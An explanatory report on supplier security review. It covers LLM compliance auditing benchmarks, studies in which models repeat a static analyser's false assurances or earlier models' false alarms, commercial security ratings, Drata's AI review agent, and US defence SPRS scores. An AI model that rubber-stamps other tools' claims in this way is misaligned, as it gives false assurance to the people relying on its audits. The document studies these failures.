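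Fixed rules also calculated how much protection each system needed. The model estimated the needs of the company's business processes, and software then assigned each system the highest need among the processes it supported. Even with correct rules, a wrong estimate or a missing link between a process and a system could make the result wrong. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, this method assigned too little protection in 23 cases.

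The results were worst on whether RecPlast met each requirement, which the model alone decided. GPT-4.1 was right on 32% of the 3,497 requirements, GPT-4o mini on 21% and gpt-oss-120b on 19%. RecPlast met 2,854 of the requirements, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have been right 82% of the time, though it would have found no faults. GPT-4.1 answered "No" 1,634 times, but only 97 requirements had "No" as the correct answer, so at least 94% of its "No" answers were wrong.

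Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but could not judge whether a passage proved that the company had done what it described. The answer options may have made this worse. A model could answer "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "Dispensable", but it had no option for saying that the documents lacked proof. A human auditor who found no proof in the documents would ask the company for more evidence.

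This system's errors were mostly false fails, while the best ReCon model's were mostly false passes. A buyer can't assume that language models are generally too strict or too lenient, so it has to run the trial on known cases described earlier with its own model and instructions.

### Results with stronger models

Most of these models are small or no longer among the most capable. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested ten then-leading models on a related task, judging from 120 excerpts whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Even the model that agreed least with human experts, OpenAI's o3 mini, reached a kappa of 0.624, above the best result in ReCon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on all but 7 excerpts.

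The comparison with ReCon is loose because *AIReg-Bench* used graded scores instead of pass/fail verdicts. A score one point away from the experts' counts as close on a graded scale, but one point can separate a pass from a fail when a buyer sets a threshold. Some models also gave higher compliance scores than the experts did, despite instructions meant to keep them from being too agreeable.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a preprint from the compliance software vendor Vanta, describes a task closer to a security audit. A model graded 16 pieces of software on 216 items derived from the SOC 2 criteria, which accountants use when they report on a service company's controls. The grading model had no information about which model had written the code or how anyone else had scored it. It awarded 172 points, and a human awarded 169.

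The grader erred in both directions, and opposite errors cancel out in a total, so the totals can be close even when individual items are graded wrongly. The human reviewed only the items that a simple pattern-matching program had failed and the passes that the model disputed. If the program and the model both passed a faulty item, nobody looked at it again.

### A model as the second reviewer

A second model might find some of the 43% of gaps that the Granite model in ReCon missed. Suppose it is equally accurate, and the buyer fails any control that either model fails. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second finds 57% of the 47 missed gaps, leaving 20. It also wrongly fails another 12 covered controls, raising false fails from 13 to 25. If both models miss the same gaps, all 47 remain.

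The real result would probably be somewhere between these. The GitHub Actions study shows that models differ, but they may have learned from similar texts and may share some mistakes. They also share any fault in the selection of passages, because neither model can read a relevant paragraph that the software leaves out.

A model can judge findings very well if it has the right answer to compare them with. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether reported findings matched documented vulnerabilities. The model agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 of 50 findings and rejected a genuine match in the other two. This result does not carry over to supplier review, because a reviewer of a new supplier has no documented answer to compare with.

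Without an answer key, the second model may simply repeat concerns raised by other models. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined an auditor model that came after a chain of other models and could name the party responsible for a defect. Its instructions said that there might be no defect and that reporting none was then correct. When one of the other models raised a false alarm in a case without a defect, the auditor still named someone 62.6% of the time. It named someone in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. The auditor almost never accused anyone unless an earlier model had raised a concern, so it would add little protection when the first model misses a problem.

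### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool*, a preprint from October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how models treat another tool's claims. The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions (short units of a program). Each pair consisted of a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers had fixed it. Eleven model configurations from four vendors (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI) carried out 16,572 audits, labelling each function "vulnerable" or "safe".

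Some audits came with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao built the analyser to control whether its notes were true. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, and cited a line as the location of the check. A false alarm stated that a fixed function lacked a check that was there. The model could have found either error by reading the function.

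True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations in the same functions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the first four configurations.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions, true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
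| deepseek-flash | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat detect fewer real vulnerabilities. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was similar but not statistically significant, because it was measured on only 29 functions. Detection also fell significantly in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in some.

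The low figures for fixed functions show that some models called almost everything vulnerable. A false alarm cannot push such a model much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes.
- Alarm shift = share of fixed functions called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes.
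- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift.

Across the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry, which would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally, averaged 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The researchers had fixed this test before running the seven models, although no outside party recorded the date.

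The written answers suggest a reason. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the models usually looked at the line, found the check and rejected the note. When a note claimed that a check was present, they often just repeated the claim. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. There were exceptions, such as qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

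To test whether proving that a check is absent is harder than finding one that is present, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in the original audits it had mostly not checked the code. Difficulty still played some part. In a comparison of 57 pairs, the model refuted every false alarm about the fixed function in 48 pairs, but every false assurance about the vulnerable function in only 36.

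### Making the model check

Telling the model to be careful did not work reliably. When Liu and Gao relabelled the analyser's assurances as claims to verify, accuracy on the affected functions rose by 18 points, but on a new set of functions the gain was about 7 points and not significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help either. The previous section suggested that human reviewers should reach a verdict before seeing the score. Reaching a verdict before seeing the analyser's notes helped deepseek-chat use true notes but gave it little protection against false assurances.

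A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked every claim against the code, and then a new call did the audit with a list of the claims the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy with true notes. Qwen-plus gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In earlier tests, listing the contradicted claims as refuted had helped more than hiding them.

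This doubles the number of calls to the model and only works if the model has the evidence needed to test the claim. Liu and Gao's models had access to the whole function. If a supplier states that all its laptops are encrypted, a model can check whether other documents repeat the statement, but it can't inspect the laptops.

The study is also limited to C and C++ functions, most no longer than 150 lines, which the models audited in isolation. The false notes were fabricated, and real tools make different mistakes. The notes came from an analyser, so the study did not test one language model reviewing another. Liu and Gao cite a related experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, in which labels such as "marked SAFE" from an earlier automated analysis influenced all eight models tested.

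Models may also accept false alarms when the evidence is a record instead of code. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), reviewer models used a register showing which clauses were still in force to check answers that cited clauses in documents. When the register wrongly marked a current clause as replaced, one model wrongly flagged all nine correct answers, compared with six without the register, and another flagged eight instead of four. This is only a hypothesis because the test covered just nine answers about three clauses, but supplier files contain many such records, including lists of expired certificates and superseded policies.

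### Reviewing clean results

The 500-supplier example showed why a buyer should review a tool's passes as well as its flags. The findings on false assurances add another reason if a language model will read the results next, because the model can repeat a statement such as "encryption verified" from a scanner's report in its verdict without anyone testing it. The buyer can require the model to verify each assurance in a separate step, and a person can check the evidence behind a sample of the passes.

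*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* gives an example of what such a sample might find. One program set up a database that, outside production, would be deleted without a final backup. The pattern-matching scorer passed it because the code calculated the dangerous setting instead of stating it as a plain value. The researchers found the defect only because they had also rechecked the items that passed for that group of programs.

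A clean result also depends on what the checklist contains. The researchers first checked 16 programs for four insecure acts and found no real problems. After adding five more kinds of act to the list, they found three serious defects in the same files, including one that could let an outsider run commands on the server. A second model applying the original list would have missed these defects, however carefully it checked each item.

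## Commercial security ratings of suppliers

A language model can audit a supplier only if it has documents to read, which suppliers don't always provide. Security rating firms avoid this problem by examining the systems that a company exposes to the internet, without the company's help. They sell the resulting score to its customers and insurers. Bitsight (2026) rates hundreds of thousands of organisations on a scale from 250 to 900. Its competitor SecurityScorecard grades more than 12 million from A to F, according to *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, a guide by the company's vice president of data science (Sohval, 2024).

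### From internet addresses to a grade

The firm first uses public registries and its own techniques to work out which domain names and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines reachable online) belong to the company. If it later sees a problem at an address, it counts the problem against the company listed for that address in its records.

Next, Bitsight collects signals. Its sensors pick up traffic from infected computers, including those in botnets (networks of machines that criminals control remotely). It also sends harmless queries to a company's servers, without trying to break in, to learn which software versions they run and which ports (entry points for outside connections) are open.

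Bitsight sorts these observations into 26 categories. Signs of infected or misused machines count for 27% of the rating, security practices such as patching and encryption for 70.5%, and risky file sharing by employees for 2.5%. In each category, Bitsight adjusts for size and ranks the company against all the others it rates. It then converts the weighted total to its rating scale and lowers the rating if the company has had a serious security incident.

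SecurityScorecard compares each company with others that have a similar number of addresses. Sohval explains that, for each type of problem, a company gets 0 if it has no findings and 1 if it has as many as the average company of its size. SecurityScorecard weights these values using machine learning, according to how closely each type of problem correlates with data breaches. It then converts the weighted total to a score from 0 to 100, where 90 or more earns an A and less than 60 an F.

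Both methods therefore grade a company relative to others. In Bitsight's example, new malware infects many companies at once, but their ratings stay about the same on average because the ranking hardly changes. A buyer can't tell from such a rating whether a supplier meets a fixed standard, and a supplier's rating can fall because other companies have improved.

### Errors in a view from outside

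Matching addresses to companies is difficult because cloud providers can reassign an address within hours. Sohval concedes that this step "can never be 100% accurate", and the guide's error figures conflict. It puts the share of domains wrongly attributed to a company at less than 5% in one place and less than 1% in another. It also cites an audit by outside experts that found 94% accuracy for IP addresses. If that means 94% of the attributed addresses were right, a company with 200 addresses on its record would be rated on about 12 that belong to someone else.

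None of these figures clearly covers the opposite mistake, in which the firm never links a server to its owner. A forgotten server may be both poorly protected and hard to attribute, so it is a likely cause of false passes.

Bitsight reports that correcting mistakes such as attributing someone else's server to a supplier usually leaves the rating unchanged, and otherwise raises it as often as it lowers it. This may reassure an insurer that covers thousands of companies, but a supplier can still lose a contract because of such a mistake.

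Neither firm can see most of what happens inside a company's network. Sohval expects SecurityScorecard to score a company too low if that company has protected a weak-looking system with internal measures. The score can also be too high, since an outside scan can't show that former employees still have working passwords. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) calls outside ratings an approximate signal that misses many aspects of a company's internal security.

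Old findings can also distort a rating. If Bitsight can confirm that a company has closed an open port, the rating reflects this immediately, but otherwise the finding counts for 60 days. SecurityScorecard's limit is 45 days for an exposed database and 15 for a missing SPF record (a list of the servers allowed to send a company's email). SecurityScorecard does daily scans of its paying customers and the suppliers they follow, but scans other companies only about once a week. It may therefore take longer to notice a repair or a new weakness at a supplier that nobody follows.

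Some of this delay is deliberate. Bitsight argues that an infection reveals poor security practices, which take months to improve, so it lets the infection's effect on the rating fade gradually. That makes sense for an insurer pricing a year's cover, but a buyer who wants to know whether a particular weakness exists today needs a current test.

The firms also weigh security problems differently, so two of them could agree on every fact about a supplier and still give it different ratings. RiskRecon (2020) considers the value at risk in the affected system, so the same flaw should count for more on a payment page than on a page of company news. SecurityScorecard deducts 10% from a company's score when a breach becomes public, and the deduction disappears over 30 days. Bitsight varies its deduction with the size of the company and the severity of the incident.

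### Evidence that ratings predict breaches

Bitsight has compared its ratings since 2015 with a database of more than 16,000 breaches and other incidents. It reports that companies with low ratings are more than five times as likely to suffer a breach as those with high ratings. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) gives the low ratings in this comparison as 400 or below and the high ratings as 700 or above. SecurityScorecard reports that companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those it grades A.

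Both firms were testing their own products, and they could count only the breaches they knew about. Sohval estimates that 60% to 89% of breaches go unreported. If companies with poor ratings are more or less likely than others to report a breach, the ratios are wrong by an unknown amount.

SecurityScorecard also used breach data to set its weights. In an earlier test, it analysed 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019, and adjusted the weights so that scores matched the likelihood of a breach more closely. Scores tuned this way will tend to fit those breaches better than future ones, so a fair test needs breaches that were not used to set the weights.

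Outside researchers have also found a connection, mostly with data from Bitsight. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared ratings that Bitsight supplied for 365,000 organisations with its own records of cyberattacks that led to an insurance notification or claim between 2018 and 2021. Bitsight (2022), which published the results, reports that the overall rating and 13 of its categories correlated with these incidents, and states that Marsh McLennan chose the method independently. Insurance records usefully supplement public reports because companies have a financial reason to report an attack to their insurer.

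Bitsight also names the data company IHS Markit as an independent verifier. But IHS Markit's *Research Signals* is a brochure for a product the two companies offered together to investors, so IHS Markit had a commercial interest in the ratings. According to the brochure, the likelihood of a breach is 2.5 times greater for companies with a low rating, which is half Bitsight's figure. The two companies may have defined "low" differently.

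The most independent support comes from two academics, Choi and Johnson, who studied the Bitsight ratings of 594 hospitals. Hospitals with low ratings were more likely to suffer a data breach, according to Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*. *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, an article by Burton on Bitsight's website, reports that low meant 400 or below. The finding is therefore of little use for choosing between suppliers rated 600 and 650.

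*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) examined how Bitsight's measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations correlated with botnet infections. One of its three authors worked for Bitsight. Bitsight observes these infections from outside and counts them in its rating, so they are a weaker test of the rating than breaches would be.

Even if the ratios are right, they don't make a grade a good basis for accepting or rejecting a single supplier. Suppose a buyer has 300 suppliers with an A and 20 with an F, and 1% of the A suppliers have a breach in a given year. If F suppliers are 13.8 times as likely to have one, the buyer should expect about three breaches in each group. About 17 of the 20 F suppliers would have no breach, and a buyer who reviewed only the F suppliers would miss about half of the breaches.

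### Different firms, same company

In *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021) invited ten rating firms to assess the researchers' own university, the University at Albany. Only four took part, because the others wanted payment first. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the work.

| Firm | Score | Share of maximum | Interpretation in the report |
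|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk |
| Bitsight | 540–570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of education |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of education |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B |

The percentages are not a fair comparison because Keskin and colleagues divided each score by the maximum, even though Bitsight's scale starts at 250. Measured from 250, the university is only 45% to 49% of the way up the scale. The firms' interpretations are more informative, and three of the four considered the university weak. ComplyScore was the exception, but it concentrates on management and compliance, and this was only its initial score before a fuller assessment.

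The firms agreed less about details. RiskRecon gave the university 8.6 out of 10 for web encryption, while Bitsight reported out-of-date encryption certificates. Hanad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that firms disagree substantially, but one university is too little to support that conclusion.

CyberCompare, a company that advises buyers of security products, asked several vendors to scan a test domain that it managed. It published examples of the findings from eight tools and confirmed 18 of these findings as valid. Only six of the eight tools reported the most common finding, a missing SPF record, and seven of the valid findings came from only one tool each. Two other findings were wrong.

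Many of these problems were minor, and the vendors did not all scan at the same time, so the differences don't show which tool is best. Still, they mean a buyer can't assume a problem is absent just because one report omits it. A second firm's report is useful mainly for its list of findings, which a reviewer can compare with the first firm's.

### The 2017 principles and how disputes work

Companies graded by rating firms wanted a way to understand and challenge their grades. More than two dozen of them, including several large banks, agreed on shared rules, according to Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017). These rules became the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017). Its listed supporters include Bitsight, SecurityScorecard, RiskRecon and FICO, as well as companies that receive ratings.

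There are six principles:

- **Transparency:** Rating firms explain their methods and types of data well enough for customers and rated companies to understand a rating. Any rated company can see its own rating and the data that changes it.
- **Dispute, correction and appeal:** Rated companies have the right to challenge a rating and provide corrections. Firms should have an appeal process and mark disputed ratings as disputed until they settle the matter.
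- **Accuracy and validation:** Firms rely on data or label a rating as expert opinion, and publish evidence that their methods work. They include validated corrections promptly.
- **Model governance:** Firms give customers reasonable notice before changing their methods, and explain how the changes may affect ratings.
- **Independence:** Whether a company is a customer has no direct effect on its rating or on its right to challenge it.
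- **Confidentiality:** Firms protect what a company discloses in a dispute and don't publicise individual ratings.

The principles set no deadline for settling a dispute and create no outside body to hear one. They also allow rating firms to keep part of their method secret. A supplier may therefore know what a rating firm has found without knowing how much fixing the problem would raise its rating. SecurityScorecard has a planning tool for estimating this. Hanad and colleagues tried to predict the effect of repairs without revealing a rating firm's formula, using 5,188 records from a commercial rating platform. Scores were harder to predict for companies with low ratings, which probably need such predictions most.

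Bitsight accepts disputes from any rated company, whether or not it is a customer. Bitsight's *Integrity marks a true security ratings authority* gives a typical time of 7 to 10 business days for disputes, although the 2023 averages were 4 business days for disputed assets and 6 for disputed findings. Appeals go to Bitsight's Policy Review Board, which also governs the rating formula and so may have to judge appeals about its own formula.

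A company can challenge its SecurityScorecard rating online by submitting evidence, such as proof that an address belongs to someone else. Sohval reports that SecurityScorecard accepts or rejects a challenge within 48 hours on average, and updates the score 48 to 72 hours after accepting it. This may be too slow for a supplier with a valid challenge if a tender closes in three days. A buyer can review the supplier's evidence directly instead of waiting for the rating to change.

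The buyer may need the supplier's help to do this. Bitsight gives the full details of a finding, such as the IP address, only to the rated company and others with legal permission. This keeps a list of weaknesses away from attackers, but a reviewer at the buyer may see a bad grade without being able to check whether the server behind it belongs to the supplier.

### Ratings as hard thresholds

Accounts of how buyers and insurers use ratings contain little evidence that they automatically reject companies below a fixed rating. Reuters reported that large companies use ratings to assess their business partners and that insurers look at them when deciding on cyber cover. Keskin and colleagues go further and describe Bitsight's scale as a way for insurers to decide whether a business can get cover, but they name no insurer and no minimum rating. Neither account documents an automatic cutoff,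 though such rules may exist in contracts and underwriting guidelines that outsiders never see.

Because of how the firms calculate ratings, a buyer that sets a minimum rating could award or deny a supplier a contract depending on when it checks. Suppose the buyer accepts only suppliers with at least a B from SecurityScorecard, which requires a score of 80. A supplier with 85 discloses a breach, and the 10% deduction lowers its score to 76.5, a C. Within 30 days the deduction is gone and the supplier qualifies again, even if it has not fixed the cause.

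Bitsight rounds ratings down to the nearest ten and warns that small changes are unlikely to be statistically significant. This is a problem for buyers who set a minimum rating. If the minimum is 700, a supplier whose rating before rounding is 699 would receive 690 and fail.

### Tools that read a supplier's documents

Some buyers also use software that reads the documents suppliers send them. The compliance software company Drata offers an AI agent that reads a supplier's security policies, test summaries and SOC 2 report. According to Drata's *Conducting a Security Review*, the agent compares these documents with the buyer's criteria and proposes a rating of the residual risk, the risk that remains despite the supplier's protections.

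Each criterion has one or more requirements. The agent marks a criterion "met" if the documents show that the supplier meets every requirement, and "not met" if they show that it fails at least one. The agent marks it "partially met" if the documents confirm some requirements but leave others unclear, and "inconclusive" if they contain too little information to decide.

The score measures gaps, so a higher score is worse. A criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on its severity. One that the supplier has not met adds its full weight, a partially met one adds half, and one that it has met adds nothing. Drata leaves inconclusive criteria out of the calculation:

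Score = points for gaps ÷ total weight of all conclusive criteria × 100%

With Drata's default settings, a score of up to 20% means "insignificant" risk, 20% to 40% "minor", 40% to 60% "moderate", 60% to 80% "major" and anything higher "critical".

Under this formula, a supplier can get a better rating by providing less evidence. Suppose there are 20 criteria, each with a weight of 3. The supplier meets 13 and fails 2, and its documents contain nothing about the other 5. Its score is 6 ÷ 45, or 13%, which is "insignificant". Now suppose it sends documents that confirm some of the requirements in each of those 5 criteria but leave others unclear. The 5 criteria become partially met and add 7.5 points, so the score rises to 13.5 ÷ 60, or 22.5%. The rating worsens to "minor", even though the buyer has more evidence of good security.

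If the supplier actually fails all five, the correct score is 21 ÷ 60, or 35%. The agent limits this problem by proposing no rating when too many criteria are inconclusive, but Drata's guide does not give the threshold.

The total can also hide a single serious gap. A supplier that meets all but one of the 20 criteria scores 5%, or "insignificant", even if the one it fails is encryption of the buyer's data.

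### What the approver sees

After the assessment, the approver sees a panel with the agent's proposed rating already selected. One button saves the rating, and another opens an explanation of the score with the status and points for each criterion. The approver can also open any criterion to see the agent's reasoning and the passages it relied on. Drata lets the approver change any status or the rating. The approver therefore has the authority that human review requires and easy access to some of the evidence.

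But the approver can save the rating without opening any of the evidence, so the click alone is not human review. The approver may have read the documents beforehand, but a saved rating doesn't prove it. The design also shows the proposed rating before the approver has to form an opinion, and the experiments described earlier suggest that this makes people rely more on a recommendation.

Opening these details helps, but they include only the passages the agent selected, so the approver may also need the original documents. Criteria marked "met" need checking too, because even the best model in the ReCon benchmark missed many real gaps. Drata's agent may do better, but the guide gives no error rate for it.

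Drata advises users to resolve inconclusive criteria before they score the risk, but the agent moves on to a follow-up questionnaire for the supplier only after the user saves the rating. The agent repeats the assessment when the supplier answers. A buyer can wait for those answers before approving the supplier, but one in a hurry can approve it with the questions still open.

An approver can also select every criterion at once and mark them all as met. This saves time for someone who has checked them, but lets someone who has read nothing replace the agent's findings with a perfect result. At the end of the review, the agent also proposes a decision, such as approval with conditions, and gives its reasons. If the approver accepts this too, the file contains a rating, a decision and a written justification, all of which may have come from the agent.

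A buyer could turn the approval into a review by requiring the approver to read the original documents for every high-severity criterion, including those marked "met", and to record a rating before seeing the agent's. The approver would also list the inconclusive criteria and explain why the buyer can accept each one. This would take longer than one click, but the agent would still save time by finding relevant passages and drafting questions for the supplier.

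## Supplier scores in US defence contracting

Private buyers can ignore commercial ratings, but US Defense Department rules require contracting officers, the officials with legal authority to award contracts, to consider certain scores before awarding a contract. The scores are in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). The rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds defence requirements to the general federal purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

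The Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) holds two kinds of score that people often confuse. One is a risk assessment, which software calculates from government records of past contracts. The other is a security score, which usually comes from the supplier's assessment of its own security against a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171.

| | Risk assessments | NIST SP 800-171 score |
|---|---|---|
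| Subject | Products, prices and past performance | Security of the supplier's computer systems |
| Who produces it | Software, daily | Usually the supplier |
| Form | Ratings such as "high risk" or "Green" | A number from −203 to 110 |
| Officer's duty | Consider it in the award decision | Verify that SPRS holds a current result |
| Likely source of error | Wrong or misleading records | An overstated self-assessment |

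A supplier can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, a factory that delivers good parts on time may earn a Green rating even if it keeps the drawings of those parts on an unprotected server.

### How SPRS assesses risk

*Subpart 204.76* of the DFARS defines three risk assessments. Item risk is the probability that a product, in its intended use, will cause safety problems, harm a mission or cost the government money. Price risk measures whether a proposed price is consistent with what the government has paid for the same thing. Supplier risk is the probability that an award will expose the purchase to poor performance or to a supply chain risk, such as sabotage by an adversary.

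SPRS takes its data on items, prices, quality, delivery and contractors from other government systems. When the Defense Department made SPRS assessments a general part of evaluating bids, commenters questioned some of these data. The final rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023), includes the department's answers to them.

One commenter argued that nobody could turn alerts about faulty and counterfeit parts into meaningful scores without reading each report, including the supplier's letters. Government and industry share these alerts through an exchange programme. The department replied that SPRS uses only alerts that the government issued and that explicitly link a company's code to a suspected counterfeit or a failure. SPRS does not search the text of the reports. These limits keep out vague alerts, but they also mean that a supplier's explanation has no effect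 on the score unless an officer reads it.

Another objection was that a contract administration system supplying delivery data was not designed to measure punctuality. The department answered that SPRS uses a record only if it can match a required delivery date to an actual one. The two dates can show that a delivery was late but not why. If the government changed a drawing a week before the deadline and nobody updated the required date, the supplier would still look late.

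### Required to consider, free to disagree

Under subpart 204.76, the officer must consider price risk and supplier risk in the award decision if SPRS has them. The officer must also consider item risk, if available, when buying a finished product that has an identifier such as a stock number. In the final rule, the Department of Defense replaced some uses of "evaluated" with "considered" to make clear that the assessments are not a separate mandatory evaluation factor. The scores are advisory because they have no fixed weight or threshold and officers must use their discretion.

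Each assessment has different rules. For item risk, someone must search SPRS before the department invites bids. A high-risk rating comes with reasons. The officer then considers how to reduce the risk, for example by consulting the programme office or adding requirements to the contract.

Officers may not rely solely on the price risk assessment when deciding whether a price is fair and reasonable. If SPRS rates a price as high risk, the officer can negotiate, or refuse the award unless further analysis justifies the price.

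The subpart has no similar ban on relying solely on the supplier risk assessment, and it does not require that the officer be given reasons for a supplier rating. The general instruction to use discretion still applies, but an officer who copies "Green" into the file without further review breaks no rule as specific as the one on price. This is a weakness because the officer considers the supplier rating both when choosing between bids and when deciding whether the chosen company is "responsible", meaning fit to receive a contract.

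Officers may not treat a missing assessment as favourable or unfavourable. This protects companies that are new to defence work, but it is hard to apply when one of two otherwise equal bidders has a Green rating and the other has none. If the officer counts Green as an advantage, the new company is at a disadvantage even though nobody marked it down. The officer can reduce this problem by looking for other evidence of the new company's performance.

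The department awarded an average of 483,364 contracts a year from 2020 to 2022, about 70% of them to small businesses. Spending ten minutes on SPRS for each award would take officers more than 80,000 hours a year. The true figure depends on exemptions and the number of bidders, but the volume explains why an officer might only glance at the colour.

### How suppliers see and challenge their ratings

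Bidders learn about the system from a standard notice in the department's invitations to bid, *252.204-7024 Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023). It says that SPRS generates assessments daily and that bidders can log in to see their own but not their competitors'. It refers them to a user's guide for the scoring method and how to challenge a rating.

The notice sets no deadline for answering a challenge and does not require the officer to delay an award in the meantime. A supplier with a valid challenge could therefore lose a contract before anyone corrects the data, as could happen with the commercial ratings in the previous section.

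The notice also allows the officer to consider any other relevant information, so a supplier that finds a wrong delivery record can send the officer the signed receipt as well as challenging the rating. Suppliers should check their assessments before each bid in case they have changed since the last one. Officers should save a dated copy of the report they used. Without it, nobody may be able to reconstruct what they saw if a losing bidder complains months later.

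### Two protests over a missing report

An agency can also be at fault for ignoring a required score. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of the US Congress, hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts. On 4 March 2025, it decided two protests against the same Air Force award, *MicroTechnologies LLC* and *SMS Data Products Group, Inc*. These were the first decisions in which GAO applied the SPRS notice, according to the National Law Review's *GAO Sustains Protest Over Agency's Failure to Conduct Price Risk Analysis*.

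The Air Force was buying communications support for an air operations centre, with work in South Carolina and Qatar. It rated three bidders "outstanding" for management and staffing. Trace Systems bid $121.4 million; MicroTechnologies, which already held the contract, bid $151.3 million; and SMS bid $199.6 million. The selecting official found MicroTechnologies' proposal marginally better than Trace's but not worth paying 25% more for, and selected Trace.

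The Air Force had included the SPRS notice in its invitation to bid, so the contracting officer had to consider price risk as well as supplier risk. The officer reported reviewing SPRS and finding no cause for concern, since Trace had a "Green" supplier risk score and no suspected counterfeits. But the file contained only a supplier risk report, and the Air Force had not run the price risk report. Good past performance does not show that a supplier's price is consistent with earlier prices.

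In the SMS case, the Air Force argued that the price risk assessment was not among its announced criteria for evaluating prices. In the MicroTechnologies case, GAO asked how the assessment works for services. The Air Force replied that SPRS calculates an "Expected Range" from past prices for an item, but that officers can search only by product details such as stock numbers, which services don't have. Because the notice allows officers to consider other relevant information, the Air Force had relied on ordinary price analysis instead.

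GAO rejected this substitute because it also found the ordinary price analysis unreasonable. It held that an agency may not use an unreasonable FAR price evaluation to satisfy the separate DFARS requirement. It upheld both protests on this point and on the faults in the price analysis.

One of those faults was an unexplained threshold. The Air Force questioned a proposed pay rate for professional staff only if it was more than 8% below the existing contractor's rate. Six of Trace's nine rates initially fell below that threshold. After Trace revised them, only one did, at 11.2% below the existing contractor's rate, and the Air Force accepted Trace's explanation for it. GAO objected that the Air Force had flagged rates "mechanically" and never explained why a company could keep qualified staff while paying them up to 8% less. Although people had chosen the threshold and compared the rates,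 they had not made the assessment that the rule required.

The Air Force had also justified some low rates by comparing Trace's pay plus benefits with the existing contractor's pay alone. This comparison was unfair because the existing contractor provided benefits too.

GAO recommended that the Air Force evaluate the proposals again, make a new decision and pay the protesters' legal costs. It also recommended ending Trace's order if another bidder won. GAO did not find that Trace's price was too low. It rejected SMS's argument that the low total price itself endangered the work, because the Air Force had not told bidders it would assess that risk.

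GAO also did not decide whether SPRS lacks price data for services or, if it does, whether a sound price analysis would have been enough. Subpart 204.76 requires officers to consider price risk only "if available in SPRS", but GAO did not discuss those words in either decision. An officer buying services can reduce the risk of a protest by running the price search anyway, saving the result even if it is empty, and explaining what other evidence they used instead.

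### The score suppliers give themselves

The security score in SPRS measures how fully a company has implemented NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as many engineering drawings.

The score uses the 110-point scale described in the first section, on which a company loses points for each requirement it has not met. There are 44 five-point requirements, 14 three-point requirements and 51 one-point requirements. The remaining requirement, a written security plan for each system, has no points because nobody can calculate a score without one. A company can therefore lose up to 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points, so the lowest possible score is 110 − 313 = −203.

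Companies get almost no credit for partly meeting a requirement. The two exceptions are encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. For these, a company with a partial solution loses three points instead of five.

There are 110 requirements and the maximum score is also 110, so a reader can easily mistake a score for the number of requirements met. One company with a score of 88 may have missed 22 one-point requirements, while another may have missed four five-point requirements and two one-point ones, and so met 104. The second company has met more requirements but may be in greater danger, because the five-point requirements are the ones that, if unmet, could most easily expose the network or its data.

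The DFARS originally provided for three levels of assessment, and each gave the department a different degree of confidence in the score:

| Assessment | Who does it | What it involves | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The company | The company reviews its own security plans | Low |
| Medium | The government | Officials review the company's assessment and documents, and ask questions | Medium |
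| High | The government | Officials also examine the systems and have the company demonstrate its controls | High |

Before awarding a contract that required an assessment, the contracting officer had to verify that SPRS held a current score, normally no more than three years old. The officer did not have to recalculate the score or examine the security plan. A High score of 104 includes evidence that somebody outside the company tested the controls, which a Basic score of 104 lacks.

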